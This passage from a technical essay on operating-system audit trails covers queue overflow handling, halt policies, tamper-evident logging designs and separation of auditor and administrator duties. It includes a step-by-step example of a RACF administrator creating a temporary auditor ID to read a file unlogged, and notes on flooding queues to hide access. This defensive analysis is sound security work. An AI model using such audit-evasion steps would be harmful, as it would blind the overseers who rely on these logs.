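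The guide therefore recommended storage fast enough for the worst case, with many users on the system and every auditable event being recorded. It also called for a warning before the storage fills. The system must audit its response to an overflow, although the guide allowed that a response built into the system's logic might take effect without a record.

### A full disk and a full queue

A disk usually fills over hours or days, so an administrator who gets a warning has time to move old records elsewhere. The queue in memory, where records wait for the system to write them, can fill in seconds even when the disk is almost empty.

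If a queue has room for Q records, and records arrive at a rate of a per second and leave at a lower rate d, an empty queue fills in:

t = Q / (a − d)

If 25,000 records arrive each second and 20,000 leave, an empty queue with room for 8,192 fills in 8,192 / 5,000, or about 1.6 seconds. From then on, the system must either lose 5,000 records a second or slow programs down until they produce no more than 20,000 a second. With the Linux kernel's default limit of 64 records, the queue would fill in 13 milliseconds.

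A larger queue gives the system more time but uses more memory. Mirantis, a cloud software company, estimates that 8,192 Linux audit records take up about 70 mebibytes. Absorbing the same excess for one minute would require room for 300,000 records, or about 2.5 gibibytes by that estimate. A larger queue may be worthwhile for short bursts, but any queue will eventually fill if records keep arriving faster than they leave.

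An IBM support page reproduces the console messages from a mainframe where this happened. SMF's buffer went from 25 to 100 per cent full in 52 seconds, and SMF began losing data about a second later. A programmer had been debugging software in CICS, IBM's transaction-processing system, and had told the debugger to stop displaying each step. CICS still ran debugging tasks before and after each command, and wrote a 3,480-byte record for each task. These were performance records, but SMF uses a single buffer for all record types when it writes to data sets, so RACF's security records from the same period could have been lost too.

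### Halting or continuing on z/OS

IBM's *Statements and parameters for SMFPRMxx* describes NOBUFFS, the z/OS setting for a full SMF buffer. With the default value, MSG, z/OS displays a message and keeps running, but SMF loses records until it has buffer space again. With HALT, z/OS enters a restartable wait state, so work stops until an operator resumes it. IBM states that no SMF data is lost with HALT.

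A site that uses log streams can set each one differently, because each has its own buffer. It could send type 80 security records to a log stream set to HALT and performance records to one set to MSG. A debugging session like the one above would then fill only the performance buffer. The system would still stop if the security buffer filled up.

Sites can also set a flood filter for a particular record type. In IBM's example, if 5,000 type 102 records arrive every second for more than 15 seconds, SMF drops further records of that type until the rate falls, then reports how many it dropped. A flood filter would be a poor choice for type 80 records, because a burst of refused requests may be the attack that an investigator needs to see.

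### Separate settings for the Linux kernel and auditd

Linux handles failures in the kernel's queue separately from failures on the disk. Grubb (2013), who wrote the manual for auditd's configuration file, explained in *What constitutes -f failure?* that the kernel's failure mode covers only errors inside the kernel, while that file covers errors outside it.

When the queue is full, the kernel normally does the following:

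1. It makes the process that caused the event wait for space, by default for up to 60 seconds.
2. If there is still no space, it discards the record and adds one to a count of lost records.
3. It applies the failure mode. Mode 0 does nothing, mode 1 (the default) reports the problem in the system's ordinary log, and mode 2 causes a kernel panic, which stops the machine immediately.

The manual page *auditctl(8)* suggests that secure sites will probably want mode 2. The failure mode also applies if the kernel runs out of memory, cannot send records to auditd, or exceeds an optional limit on records per second. That limit prevents denial-of-service attacks but causes the kernel to drop records, according to a comment in android-kvm's copy of the kernel source.

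For the disk, auditd has four settings. man.cx's *auditd.conf* suggests values for sites that follow CAPP:

| Condition | Suggested action |
|---|---|
| Free space falls below a first threshold | Email the administrator |
| Free space falls below a lower threshold | Switch to single-user mode, which restricts the machine to its console |
| The disk partition is full | Switch to single-user mode or shut down |
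| auditd gets an error when writing | Log a warning, switch to single-user mode or shut down, depending on local policy |

The manual also recommends giving the audit trail its own partition. Without one, a user such as rortiz could trigger a shutdown just by filling the disk with ordinary files.

Two of auditd's other options undermine the trail as evidence. With "rotate", auditd deletes the oldest log file to make room, so an intruder could erase the evidence of a break-in by generating enough new records. With "suspend", auditd stops writing records to disk but still receives them from the kernel. The kernel's queue may therefore never fill, and the machine may keep running even if an administrator has set the kernel to panic.

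### Windows and Solaris

Windows has a policy called "Shut down system immediately if unable to log security audits", named CrashOnAuditFail in the registry. It usually takes effect when the security log is full and Windows may not overwrite old entries. The machine then stops with error code C0000244. TechNet's *services denied and computers unresponsive when security event log is full* tells administrators to archive the log afterwards and set CrashOnAuditFail to 1 to keep the policy or 0 to disable it.

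Microsoft says it chose to halt the system to meet a certification requirement that auditable events must not occur if the system cannot log them. It traces this to both C2 and the Common Criteria. CAPP does require the ability to block audited actions when the trail is full, but the C2 text has no such rule, and the Center's guide allows auditing to stop. CAPP doesn't require the whole machine to halt, since a system could comply by refusing only the actions it cannot record.

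Solaris comes closer to that. It distinguishes synchronous events, where the kernel can suspend the thread that is trying to deliver the record, from asynchronous ones, where it cannot. illumos' *auditon.2*, a manual page from an open-source descendant of Solaris, describes the latter as "non-attributable". Two settings, cnt and ahlt, control the response, and Oracle's *Audit Policy* (2020) sets out the combinations:

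| Setting | Synchronous event | Asynchronous event |
|---|---|---|
| cnt on, ahlt off (default in Solaris 11.4) | Count the loss and continue | Count the loss and continue |
| cnt off, ahlt off | Make the program wait | Count the loss and continue |
| cnt off, ahlt on | Make the program wait | Panic |
| cnt on, ahlt on | Count the loss and continue | Panic |

With both settings off, a full queue delays only the programs that produce records. In an example from SmartOS's *AUDITCONFIG(8)*, programs start waiting when 100 records are undelivered and resume when the number falls to 10. Waiting also reduces the arrival rate a in the formula above, so the queue can drain. But programs may appear to hang, and they will wait indefinitely if nothing frees any space.

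The default has changed over time. The illumos manual describes suspending processes as the default, but Oracle now ships Solaris with cnt on, so the system drops records and counts how many it dropped. The evaluated configuration of the older Trusted Solaris did not allow cnt.

### What official baselines require

US defence guides generally call for halting but allow an exception. For z/OS, STIG Viewer's *IBM z/OS NOBUFFS in SMFPRMxx must be properly set (default is MSG)* (2026) requires HALT but permits MSG "if availability is an overriding concern". It applies to mainframes that use the access-control product Top Secret, and STIG Viewer (2026) has the same rule for another such product. For Solaris 11, Tenable's *The operating system must shut down by default upon audit failure* calls for turning ahlt on and cnt off, the reverse of Oracle's default, and allows a similar exception.

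The Solaris rule is better justified than the z/OS rule. The reason given for the z/OS rule is that staff need to know when a system is at risk of failing to process its audit logs. That is a good reason for a warning, which MSG also provides, but a weak one for stopping a mainframe. The reason given for the Solaris rule is that running without working audit can lead to undocumented access or changes.

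The Center for Internet Security (CIS), which publishes widely used security baselines, gives different advice for Linux and Windows. Its stricter Level 2 baseline for Debian, reproduced in Tenable's *CIS Debian Linux 11 v1.0.0 L2 Server*, has auditd shut the machine down when disk space is nearly gone, on the grounds that detecting unauthorised access matters more than availability in high-security settings. Its general Level 1 baseline for Windows, also reproduced by Tenable, requires CrashOnAuditFail to be disabled. Datadog's *Configure auditd admin_space_left Action on Low Disk Space* gives a less drastic rule for Linux, which switches the machine to single-user mode unless the site needs availability more than a complete log.

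Because of these exceptions, a site can comply with most of the rules and still drop records if it can argue that its service must stay up. Most operators of a hospital or payment system could argue this easily. z/OS, Linux and Solaris 11.4 all keep running by default and halt only if an administrator sets them to.

### Outages caused by auditing

Halting has caused outages, including some over very few lost records. Red Hat's *VMcore analysis on "Kernel panic"* reproduces the log of a Linux machine with a queue limit of 8,192. The queue reached 8,193, the kernel counted one lost record, and the machine panicked. Thousands of records were still waiting in memory. A panic can destroy them, so halting to protect the trail may lose far more records than the one that triggered the halt.

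Whether those records survive depends on the system. Oracle explains that an administrator can recover the Solaris queue by hand from a saved crash dump, a copy of memory made when the machine fails. The z/OS wait state avoids the problem because the operator can resume the system, which makes it a much better way to halt than a Linux panic.

Another machine described in Red Hat's *System panics with "Kernel panic"* panicked after losing 57 records, while running chown, an ordinary command that changes a file's owner. Red Hat lists versions 5 to 9 of its Linux system as affected by these panics.

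A Windows fault caused the same result without any shortage of space. Administrators had configured Windows to archive the security log when it was full, so CrashOnAuditFail should not have applied. According to Microsoft, the event log service raised the "audit failed" error before archiving the log, and the computer crashed. Microsoft issued a fix.

Making programs wait has also caused outages:

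- Erdahl, in *question on audit_backlog settings and how to prevent the sytem from hanging*, reported that a server at US Bank hung when audit events rose from about 50,000 to 200,000 an hour. That is only 56 a second on average, but the program receiving the events was using almost all of a processor's time.
- On a machine described in Red Hat's *Message "audit: backlog limit exceeded"*, auditd was stuck for about 11 hours because something had frozen the file system to which it was writing. Other processes were stuck too, so audit may not have been the main cause of the hang.
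- Oracle's *Audit Backlog Becoming Full Freezes System or Triggers RAC Node Eviction* (2024) warns that a full queue can freeze a Linux server or cause a database cluster to expel it.

The most serious problem with waiting is deadlock. If auditd itself does something that needs an audit record while the queue is full, and the kernel makes it wait for space, the wait never ends, because auditd is the program that empties the queue. Moore (2021), in *audit: improve robustness of the audit queue handling*, noted that the kernel has to exempt certain events from the queue limit for this reason. But the exemption let the queue grow without limit if auditd got stuck. Moore's patch made the kernel give up on each attempt to send a record after a tenth of a second, so that it could manage the queue instead of waiting for auditd.

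Red Hat's *Deadlock between auditd and kauditd when audit_backlog_limit has been reached* describes a related hang, in which many processes were waiting for queue space. The machine had been running for almost ten days and had lost about 1.2 billion records, an average of roughly 1,400 a second if the count began at startup.

These support articles show that such failures happen, but not how often. There seems to be no public account of a z/OS outage caused by HALT, though mainframe operators rarely publish such details. For the service processor that manages its SPARC servers, Fujitsu advises against suspending when the log is full, because this may cause faults or a restart. It recommends the default, which discards new records and counts them.

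### Counting what was lost

SMF has kept such a count for more than fifty years. A manual from IBM (1973) already lists record type 7, "Data Lost". According to IBM's *Record type 7 (X'07')*, this record contains the number of records SMF failed to write and when the loss began and ended. SMF cannot write the type 7 record until buffer space becomes available, so it follows the records that were already waiting. Field descriptions from BMC, a mainframe software company, show that it can also include the name of the affected log stream. The original count field holds values up to 65,535, and a later field holds larger numbers.

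Suppose rortiz is suspected of reading PAYROLL.SALARIES on a day when RACF was logging every access to it. The trail contains no such access, but a type 7 record shows that 1,204 records were lost between 10:42:03 and 10:42:09. The investigator cannot rule out an access in those six seconds, but for the rest of the day the absence of a record is still good evidence that rortiz did not read the data set. If SMF had dropped the same records without reporting it, the investigator would either trust the trail too much or, knowing that it sometimes loses records, have reason to doubt it for the whole day.

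An access at a random moment of the day would have about a 1 in 14,400 chance of falling within a six-second gap. That figure doesn't apply if rortiz caused the overflow to hide the access. In that case, the records just before the gap may show which job was flooding the buffer, and the investigator can check other logs for the same six seconds.

Linux keeps a less useful count. The command `auditctl -s` displays how many records were lost because the queue overflowed, but not when. The kernel's warnings in the ordinary log may give the times, unless the site has chosen the silent failure mode. An administrator can also reset the counter. A separate total, described in *audit_reset_backlog_wait_time_actual(3)*, shows how long system calls have waited for queue space, so it can reveal that a queue is too small before any records are lost.

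Solaris counts dropped records and how many times it made a thread wait. Oracle's *Understanding Audit Policy* (2020) recommends that sites with cnt on also turn on the seq policy, which adds a sequence number to every record. If record 5,310 follows record 5,297, twelve are missing, and the times of the two surviving records show roughly when they were lost. As with Apple's sequence numbers, this method cannot detect records lost at the end of the trail.

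These counts can't restore the lost data, as Broadcom's *Lost SMF Data* points out for SMF, and they don't show what kinds of events were lost. In the example above, the 1,204 records could all be performance data from a debugging session, or one of them could record rortiz opening the salary file. A site that gives its security records a separate log stream can at least tell from the type 7 record whether that stream was affected.

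## Protecting records after an intruder gains full privilege

An operating system can store every record correctly and still lose the whole trail to an intruder who takes over the kernel. In *Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability*, Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) trace this problem to a 1974 security evaluation of Multics. They explain that the problem received little direct attention at the time because the Orange Book focused on holding registered users accountable and was meant for systems in which kernel flaws would be rare. Researchers now report hundreds of flaws in the Linux and Windows kernels. In *HARDLOG*, Ahmad, Lee and Peinado cite a finding that investigators saw signs of log tampering in 72 per cent of the attacks they examined.

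### Write-once storage and forwarding

Write-once storage and forwarding to a separate computer, both covered in the National Computer Security Center's 1987 guide, keep an intruder from altering or erasing stored records.

Write-once drives are still sold, but Ahmad and colleagues found them impractical for most companies. Someone has to visit the machine to replace a full drive, which is awkward when employees work from home. An administrator who wants to read the records remotely has to go through the machine's own operating system, and if an intruder controls that system, the administrator can't verify that the records came from the drive. The drives are also slow because manufacturers design them for archives, and one took 128 milliseconds to store a megabyte.

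Forwarding records to a server avoids the visits but depends on the network. Mishra and Sekar built a forwarding system, WinSeal, on top of eAudit. It sends records over an encrypted connection to a server that lets the machine add records but not change or remove them. With their faster method of emptying idle processors' caches, WinSeal slowed demanding benchmarks by 9.5 per cent in total. But if the network is interrupted for even a fraction of a second, records pile up on the machine under attack.

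An audit system could avoid leaving records exposed by making each program wait until its record was safely stored, but this is very slow with ordinary storage. Ahmad and colleagues measured 90 microseconds to send one 512-byte block over USB 3.0, or about 12,000 blocks a second, while a busy machine can produce hundreds of thousands of records a second. Sending 2,000 blocks together raised the rate about 41-fold. Audit systems therefore collect records in memory and send them in batches.

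### Securing each record as it is made

*Logging to the Danger Zone* (Paccagnella, Liao and colleagues, 2020) showed that an intruder who gains full privilege can remove records after the system creates them but before it secures them, however well the system protects the final store.

This delay matters because some attacks are quick. Mishra and Sekar looked at 15 recent flaws that give an ordinary Linux user full privilege, and the three fastest published exploits took 8 to 15 milliseconds. Under heavy load, auditd and the monitoring tool Sysdig took one to ten seconds to get a record to disk.

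In KennyLoggings, the system presented in *Logging to the Danger Zone*, the kernel computes a cryptographic tag for each record as it creates the record, before queuing it. An intruder can still delete the record from memory, but an auditor who later checks the tags will detect the deletion.

The tag comes from a message authentication code, a function G(K, M) that computes a short value from a secret key K and a record M. Anyone with the key can check a record by recomputing its tag, but nobody can feasibly work out the right tag for an altered record without the key. But the kernel needs the key to make tags, so the key has to be in the machine's memory, where an intruder with full privilege can read it.

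KennyLoggings therefore uses each key once. After tagging record i, it computes the next key with a hash function H and erases the old one:

K(i+1) = H(K(i))

H is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. An intruder who takes over after the third record finds K(4) and can calculate every later key, but cannot recover K(3). Cryptographers call this property forward security. The auditor keeps a copy of K(1) on another machine and can derive all the keys from it.

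Hoang, Wu and Yuan, in *Faster Yet Safer*, added a way to cover the whole trail with a single running tag:

T(i) = T(i−1) XOR G(K(i), M(i))

XOR compares two strings of bits and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. T(0) is all zeros. Earlier designs could not combine tags this way because they used one key for all the records in a period. Swapping two records that share a key leaves the XOR unchanged, so the auditor would not notice. With a new key for every record, the order affects the result.

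### A three-record example

Suppose rortiz logs in, reads the salary file and then runs a program that exploits a kernel flaw. The tags below are invented and only two hexadecimal digits long, whereas KennyLoggings and its successors use tags of at least 64 bits.

| i | Record M(i) | G(K(i), M(i)) | Running tag T(i) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rortiz logs in | 5A | 5A |
| 2 | rortiz opens `/payroll/salaries` | C3 | 99 |
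| 3 | rortiz starts an unfamiliar program | 1F | 86 |

The program takes over the kernel just after the third record. Memory then holds the running tag, 86, and the next key, K(4), but no longer holds the first three keys.

If rortiz deletes record 2, the auditor receives two records and the tag 86. The auditor applies K(1) to the login and K(2) to the next record in the file, which is now the program start. If the second calculation gives 74, the result is 5A XOR 74 = 2E, which does not match 86, so the auditor knows something has changed. To hide the deletion, rortiz would have to replace 86 with 2E, but calculating 2E requires K(2). With a 64-bit tag, a guess has about one chance in 18 billion billion of being right.

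A mismatch in the final tag does not show where the problem is. If the system also stores the running tag from time to time, the auditor can find the last point where the records and the tag agree, and trust the records up to it. But Zhao and colleagues point out that storing those tags unencrypted creates a new weakness. Suppose the file contains T(1), which is 5A. rortiz deletes records 2 and 3 and changes the final tag from 86 to 5A. The auditor receives one record, computes 5A and finds a match, so the trail appears to end with an ordinary login.

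Nitro, the system by Zhao and colleagues, encrypts the stored tags to prevent this. Besides the key, the machine holds a secret state S(i), and after each record it uses a function F to derive three new values from that state:

- the next state, S(i+1) = F(S(i), 0)
- the next key, K(i+1) = F(S(i), 1)
- a mask, W(i) = F(S(i), 2)

The output of F looks random to anyone who doesn't know S(i). When Nitro stores a tag, it writes T(i) XOR W(i) and overwrites the old state. If W(1) is 3D, the file contains 5A XOR 3D = 67. rortiz can read 67 but needs 3D to recover 5A, and the state that produced 3D no longer exists on the machine. The auditor has the initial key and state, and can recompute everything.

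### KennyLoggings and QuickLog

KennyLoggings slowed programs that generate many records by between 8 and 11 per cent in its developers' tests. Hoang and colleagues identified several other drawbacks. To save time, KennyLoggings computes 200,000 keys in advance, which take up 3.2 megabytes of kernel memory. Holding more secret data also makes it easier for an attacker to infer some of it indirectly, for example from the timing of memory accesses. Each record needs 19 extra bytes for its tag, which increases storage by about 5 per cent.

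Hoang and colleagues built two replacements. QuickLog still stores a tag for every record but needs only 32 bytes of secret data. It uses AES, an encryption standard approved for US government use, so federal agencies could adopt it. QuickLog2 keeps only the running tag, needs 48 bytes of secret data and signs a 256-byte record in 205 nanoseconds, compared with 362 for KennyLoggings. Not storing a tag for every record also protects QuickLog2 from an intruder who cuts off the end of the trail. An auditor using KennyLoggings or QuickLog has to guard against this another way, such as by having the machine sign a known message just before the check.

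Both systems performed much worse when Mishra and Sekar tested them under heavier loads. Programs took roughly 500 to 900 per cent longer on one core, and the overhead rose to about 3,000 per cent on eight cores. They reproduced the published figures of around 10 per cent only with light workloads like those in the original papers. Part of the slowdown comes from auditd, on which both systems are based, but most of it comes from signing, because the kernel signs records one at a time while the other processors wait.

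A more basic problem is that accidentally lost records cause false alarms. If the kernel signs record 2 and then drops it because a queue is full, the auditor applies K(2) to record 3, just as when rortiz deleted the record. The check then fails for record 3 and all later records. A crash can have the same effect because it destroys records and tags still in memory. Ahmad and colleagues consider these false alarms a serious drawback because administrators already get too many warnings.

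WinSeal includes optional tags that avoid much of this trouble. It numbers each record and uses the number to choose the key, so if record 2 is missing, the auditor can still verify record 3. Only the numbering has to happen in sequence, and processors can compute the tags in parallel. With tags turned on, the total overhead was 15 per cent. Mishra and Sekar acknowledge that an ordinary user could overload the machine so that it drops incriminating records. They leave administrators to decide whether a missing number indicates an attack. Tolerating gaps seems better than using a check that fails after every overflow, but an administrator who gets used to gaps may overlook one caused by an attack.

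### Keeping the records with HardLog and OmniLog

Tags can prove that someone deleted a record but cannot restore it. An investigator who knows only that records are missing has to treat every file on the machine as compromised. HardLog and OmniLog use hardware to keep the records out of the intruder's reach.

HardLog sends audit records to a small separate computer attached by USB. Ahmad and colleagues built the device from a hobbyist circuit board and an ordinary solid-state drive for $120. It adds new records at the end of its storage and deletes old ones only on an authenticated command from the administrator. It needs a backup power source, such as a capacitor, to finish writing if an intruder cuts the power.

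To limit the slowdown, HardLog treats two groups of system calls differently. For 11 calls that attackers often use to take control, such as those that start a program or change a user's privileges, the kernel waits until the device has received the record and everything queued before it. For 33 more frequent calls, such as reading a file, the program continues at once and the record follows within a fixed time:

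d = 2t + c

Here t is the time needed to send a full buffer and c is the time needed to free the processor and the connection. The factor of two accounts for a record that arrives just after HardLog has started sending the previous batch. With a one-megabyte buffer, t was about 6 milliseconds, and the longest delay Ahmad and colleagues measured was under 15 milliseconds. A ten-megabyte buffer raised the maximum to 83 milliseconds. HardLog gives its sending program the highest priority so that an attacker cannot delay it by keeping the processor busy.

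Researchers disagree about whether 15 milliseconds is short enough. Ahmad and colleagues argue that real attacks usually involve sequences of calls that last hundreds of milliseconds, so most of the evidence would be safe. Gandhi and colleagues needed only about 5 milliseconds on their own machine to load code into the kernel and overwrite a known memory address. Both can be right, because even against a fast attack HardLog would preserve records of the login and the preparations, but it might lose the last few records, which could be the ones that reveal the flaw.

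OmniLog removes the delay by copying each record into protected memory, which is much faster than sending it to a device:

1. When a program makes a system call, the kernel creates a compact record and holds the call.
2. A security monitor, which runs with more privilege than the kernel, copies the record to memory that the kernel cannot access.
3. The kernel carries out the call.
4. A separate trusted component later writes the records to a drive that the kernel cannot access either. If someone tries to shut the machine down, the monitor first makes sure that this has happened.

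Gandhi and colleagues built versions of OmniLog for Arm and x86 processors, using protection features that many current machines have. OmniLog recorded every system call and slowed eight common applications by an average of 3.2 per cent on Arm and 3.6 per cent on x86, compared with about 29 per cent for auditd with the same coverage. Its records were five to six times smaller than auditd's. The database SQLite slowed noticeably more than the other applications because it can make over 550,000 system calls per second on each core.

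OmniLog's guarantee depends on the monitor having no serious flaws. In Anderson's terms, the monitor should be small enough to verify. Gandhi and colleagues added fewer than 600 lines of code to it on each platform. But the x86 version is part of KVM, a full-featured system for running virtual machines, and an attacker might exploit a flaw anywhere in KVM. Gandhi and colleagues suggest a smaller monitor for real use. Neither prototype yet lets an administrator retrieve the records remotely.

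### Nitro and its test results

Nitro needs no special hardware or kernel changes, because it runs entirely in eBPF. Zhao and colleagues designed the recording and the signing together. Each processor core has its own key, state and running tag, so cores do not wait for one another. On a machine with 36 cores, this takes about 1.2 kilobytes of secret data. AES is too slow in eBPF without hardware acceleration, so Nitro uses Chaskey, a simpler message authentication code designed for small devices.

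They tested Nitro on virtual machines with 36 logical cores and 300 gigabytes of memory, running Ubuntu 22.04 on an AMD server. The stress tests were eAudit's seven benchmarks, including a simulated mail server and a build of the Linux kernel. They repeated each experiment 30 times and measured losses with 16 threads:

| System | Records lost across the seven stress tests |
|---|---|
| Nitro | 0–2.2% |
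| eAudit, without tags | 0–4.9% |
| eAudit with Nitro's tags added | 10–52% |
| QuickLog2 | 31–98% |

The third row is good evidence that the design matters more than the cryptography, because the same tags caused heavy losses when Zhao and colleagues simply added them to eAudit. In the mail-server test with 16 threads, using a separate key for each core accounted for 80 per cent of the variation in running time among four versions of the system.

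Zhao and colleagues report that Nitro performed 10 to 25 times better than existing systems under stress and 2 to 10 times better with everyday programs such as a web browser. Those existing systems must be protected ones, because Nitro's overhead was similar to or only somewhat lower than eAudit's. One of them, NoDrop, isolates records with a feature of Intel processors and guarantees that none are lost. Nitro's overhead averaged less than a tenth of NoDrop's.

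Nitro's evaluation also included two kinds of tampering, each staged 20 times. One cut off a trail of 25 system calls at a random point. Nitro detected the change every time and correctly identified the untouched records. For this test, however, it stored an encrypted tag with every record. It normally stores tags only occasionally, so an auditor would recover less.

Nitro loses few records, but even one loss could be a problem. Under its formula, if a record disappears after Nitro has signed it, the remaining records for that core no longer match the tag, as with QuickLog2. In the mail-server test, Nitro lost about 0.4 per cent of records, or one in 270. Nitro also leaves signed records in memory for up to about a second to save work. Zhao and colleagues see no harm in this, because an intruder could delete the records from the machine's disk just as easily. But the delay makes Nitro poorly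 suited to forwarding records to another machine, because an intruder can destroy more of them the longer they stay on the original one.

### The five systems compared

The overheads below come from each system's developers unless the table says otherwise. They are not directly comparable, because the developers used different programs, loads and lists of system calls.

| System | What it guarantees for records made before the takeover | Special hardware | Overhead | Records lost under load |
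|---|---|---|---|---|
| KennyLoggings (2020) | Detects changes; needs an extra step to detect a cut-off end | None, but a modified kernel | 8–11%; about 3,000% in Mishra and Sekar's heaviest test | Not measured in the Nitro tests |
| QuickLog2 (2022) | Detects changes, including a cut-off end | None, but a modified kernel | About 10%; about 3,000% in the same heavy test | 31–98% |
| HardLog (2022) | Preserves all but the last 15 milliseconds, and everything up to a critical call | A separate audit device | 6.3% | None by design; programs wait |
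| OmniLog (2023) | Preserves every record | A protected drive and processor protection features | 3.2–3.6% | None by design; programs wait |
| Nitro (2025) | Detects changes and identifies untouched records | None | Similar to or lower than eAudit's | 0–2.2% |

OmniLog offers the strongest protection with the lowest reported overhead, but only on machines set up for it. Like HardLog, it stops work when its storage is full, so an administrator has to collect old records before then. For an ordinary Linux machine with a reliable network, forwarding records quickly to a locked-down server is probably the most practical choice, with tags to cover interruptions.

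### Whether the trail contains the attack at all

Protecting records achieves little if the system never made the relevant ones. Gandhi and colleagues collected 164 published kernel exploits from the previous 15 years and extracted the system calls each one used. They then compared these calls with seven sets of audit rules:

| Source of the rules | Average share of an exploit's calls covered | Exploits with no call covered |
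|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attack techniques | 14.7% | 60 |
| US manual for defence contractors | 12.4% | 77 |
| Payment card industry standard | 10.0% | 122 |
| German protection profile for operating systems | 9.8% | 77 |
| US defence guide for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 8 | 9.8% | 77 |
| Microsoft Defender for Linux | 10.2% | 80 |
| Earlier academic systems, including HardLog | 15.4% | 11 |

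Under five of the seven rule sets, more than 40 per cent of the exploits would have left no trace. Their programmers had published them to demonstrate flaws and had not tried to avoid auditing, so a careful attacker could presumably escape it more often. The exploits together used 146 different system calls, so Gandhi and colleagues concluded that an audit system should record every call.

The study probably overstates how invisible these attacks would be, because Gandhi and colleagues compared lists of calls and did not run the exploits on an audited machine. An attacker normally has to log in, copy the exploit to the machine and start it, and rules that miss the exploit's own calls may record some of those steps. One record of an unfamiliar program starting could also be more useful than many records of its memory requests. Still, the results show that complying with a well-known standard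 does not guarantee that the trail will contain enough to explain how an intruder took over the kernel.

### Records made after the takeover

The limit that Schneier and Kelsey described applies to all five systems, so none can guarantee that a record made after the takeover is true. In the example, rortiz holds K(4) and can produce a correct tag for any fourth record, such as a false one showing that mchen logged in. HardLog's device accepts whatever the kernel sends, and OmniLog's monitor copies whatever the kernel passes to it, because both rely on the kernel to report events accurately.

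The auditor may not know when the takeover happened. The mathematical guarantee in Zhao and colleagues covers records up to the last matching tag or the takeover, whichever comes first, but a tag that rortiz made with K(4) looks the same as one the uncompromised kernel would have made. An investigator has to date the takeover from signs in the earlier records, such as the unfamiliar program in record 3, or in the logs of other machines that the intruder did not control.

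## Separating the auditor from the administrator

An administrator who also runs the audit can switch off recording, act, and switch it on again. Cryptographic tags and write-once storage do not help, because the system never creates the records they would protect. The National Computer Security Center warned in its 1987 guide that giving one person both jobs makes security depend on "a single, unaccountable individual".

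### The remedies in the 1987 guide

Besides a background check and a separate auditor, the guide suggests watching the administrator for unexplained changes in routine. It also suggests allowing one person to turn auditing off and only a different person to turn it back on.

Suppose Silva is allowed to stop auditing, but only Novak is allowed to restart it. Silva can still stop it and copy the salary file, but can't turn it back on before anyone notices. Novak will find auditing off and can ask why. The rule fails if Novak restarts auditing without asking, if the two cooperate, or if Silva can reboot a machine that turns auditing on at startup. The rule must also cover the choice of which events to record, since Silva could otherwise stop recording file openings and leave the rest of the audit running.

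The Orange Book's classes required less than this. According to the guide, operators could do every job at C2 and B1, including the auditor's. B2 required the system to support separate operator and administrator functions. At B3, the system also had to identify the security administrator's functions, and taking on that role required a distinct action that the system could audit. Two-person control was only a suggestion at every class.

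### How RACF divides the work

IBM already had a separate manual for auditors, the *RACF Auditor's Guide* (1984), three years before the Center's guide appeared. RACF divides the work by means of attributes on each user ID:

| Attribute | Main powers | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| SPECIAL | Create users and set the rules on who may use what | Cannot change the auditor's logging settings |
| AUDITOR | Read all profiles and choose what RACF logs | Cannot change access rules |
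| ROAUDIT | Read the same profiles and settings | Cannot change access rules or logging |

IBM compares the RACF auditor to a bank's financial auditor, who tests controls that someone else has set up. If an administrator with the SPECIAL attribute but not AUDITOR tries to use an auditor's option, RACF ignores the option and by default logs the attempt. In z/OS 2.2, IBM added ROAUDIT, a read-only auditor attribute that gives no extra access to the protected data. IBM's *The ROAUDIT attribute* suggests it for external auditors, who need to examine the controls but should not be able to alter them.

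Three system-wide options help to record the privileged users themselves. IBM's *Setting and listing audit controls* gives their defaults:

| Option | What RACF logs | Default |
|---|---|---|
| SAUDIT | Commands from SPECIAL users | On |
| OPERAUDIT | Accesses that RACF allowed only because the user had OPERATIONS, the maintenance attribute | Off |
| AUDIT(USER) | Changes to user profiles | Off |

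A US defence rule, STIG Viewer's *IBM RACF OPERAUDIT SETROPTS value must set to OPERAUDIT* (2026), requires sites to turn OPERAUDIT on. Even then, some programs can exempt a request from RACF logging, and OPERAUDIT does not override the exemption. If a maintenance user reached PAYROLL.SALARIES this way, RACF would not record the access.

An auditor can turn off SAUDIT in RACF. The competing product Top Secret always records administrators' successful actions, and according to Broadcom, nobody can disable this. Top Secret is therefore closer to the Center's recommendation that security administrators be unable to exclude themselves from the audit.

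Like a resource owner, an auditor can reduce the logging of a single data set without leaving a record. RACF logs the change only if someone has turned on AUDIT(DATASET), which is off by default, or has chosen to log everything that auditor does.

### Who can appoint an auditor

The main weakness in RACF's separation is that SPECIAL users appoint the auditors. IBM's *ADDUSER (Add user profile)* states that only someone with SPECIAL can create a user with AUDITOR. Suppose JNOVAK has SPECIAL but not AUDITOR, and wants to read PAYROLL.SALARIES without leaving a record:

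1. JNOVAK creates a second user ID, TEMP01, with the AUDITOR attribute.
2. JNOVAK logs in as TEMP01 and turns off SAUDIT and any extra logging on the data set.
3. Under the original ID, JNOVAK grants themselves access to the data set, reads it and removes the access again.
4. JNOVAK uses TEMP01 to restore the logging, then deletes TEMP01.

With the default settings, RACF logs the creation of TEMP01 because SAUDIT is still on, and its deletion because SAUDIT is on again by then. It always logs SETROPTS, the command that turns SAUDIT off and on. An investigator would therefore see that someone had created an auditor, switched off logging for a while and deleted the auditor. RACF's records would not show what happened in between, but SMF's type 14 records, if the site keeps them, would show that JNOVAK had read the data set.

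However, RACF logs the appointment of an auditor only under some settings. IBM's *Logging* lists the events that RACF always records, and creating or changing a user is not among them. If an auditor has turned SAUDIT off to save space and AUDIT(USER) is also off, JNOVAK can create TEMP01 without leaving a record. Sites should therefore turn on both AUDIT(USER) and SAUDIT, and have someone outside the administration team review every new grant of AUDITOR.

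Even the events that RACF always logs may not reach the trail. RSH Consulting's *RACF Tips* (2017) points out that SMF's settings can exclude record types by number. Someone who controls those settings could exclude type 80. RSH Consulting advises auditors to ask for the SMF settings of every z/OS system.

### Linux, SELinux and Solaris

Linux divides root's powers into capabilities, which a process can hold separately. Three of them concern auditing:

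- CAP_AUDIT_CONTROL lets a process change the audit rules or turn auditing off.
- CAP_AUDIT_WRITE lets login software and similar programs add their own records.
- CAP_AUDIT_READ lets a program receive a live copy of the records from the kernel.

A site could give its administrators root sessions without CAP_AUDIT_CONTROL. The kernel would then refuse their changes to the audit rules, but they could still delete the log file or edit the rules that load at the next startup. They could also use systemd, which has every capability, to start a program that changes the rules. Capabilities are useful for limiting what a compromised service can do, but on their own they barely restrict an administrator.

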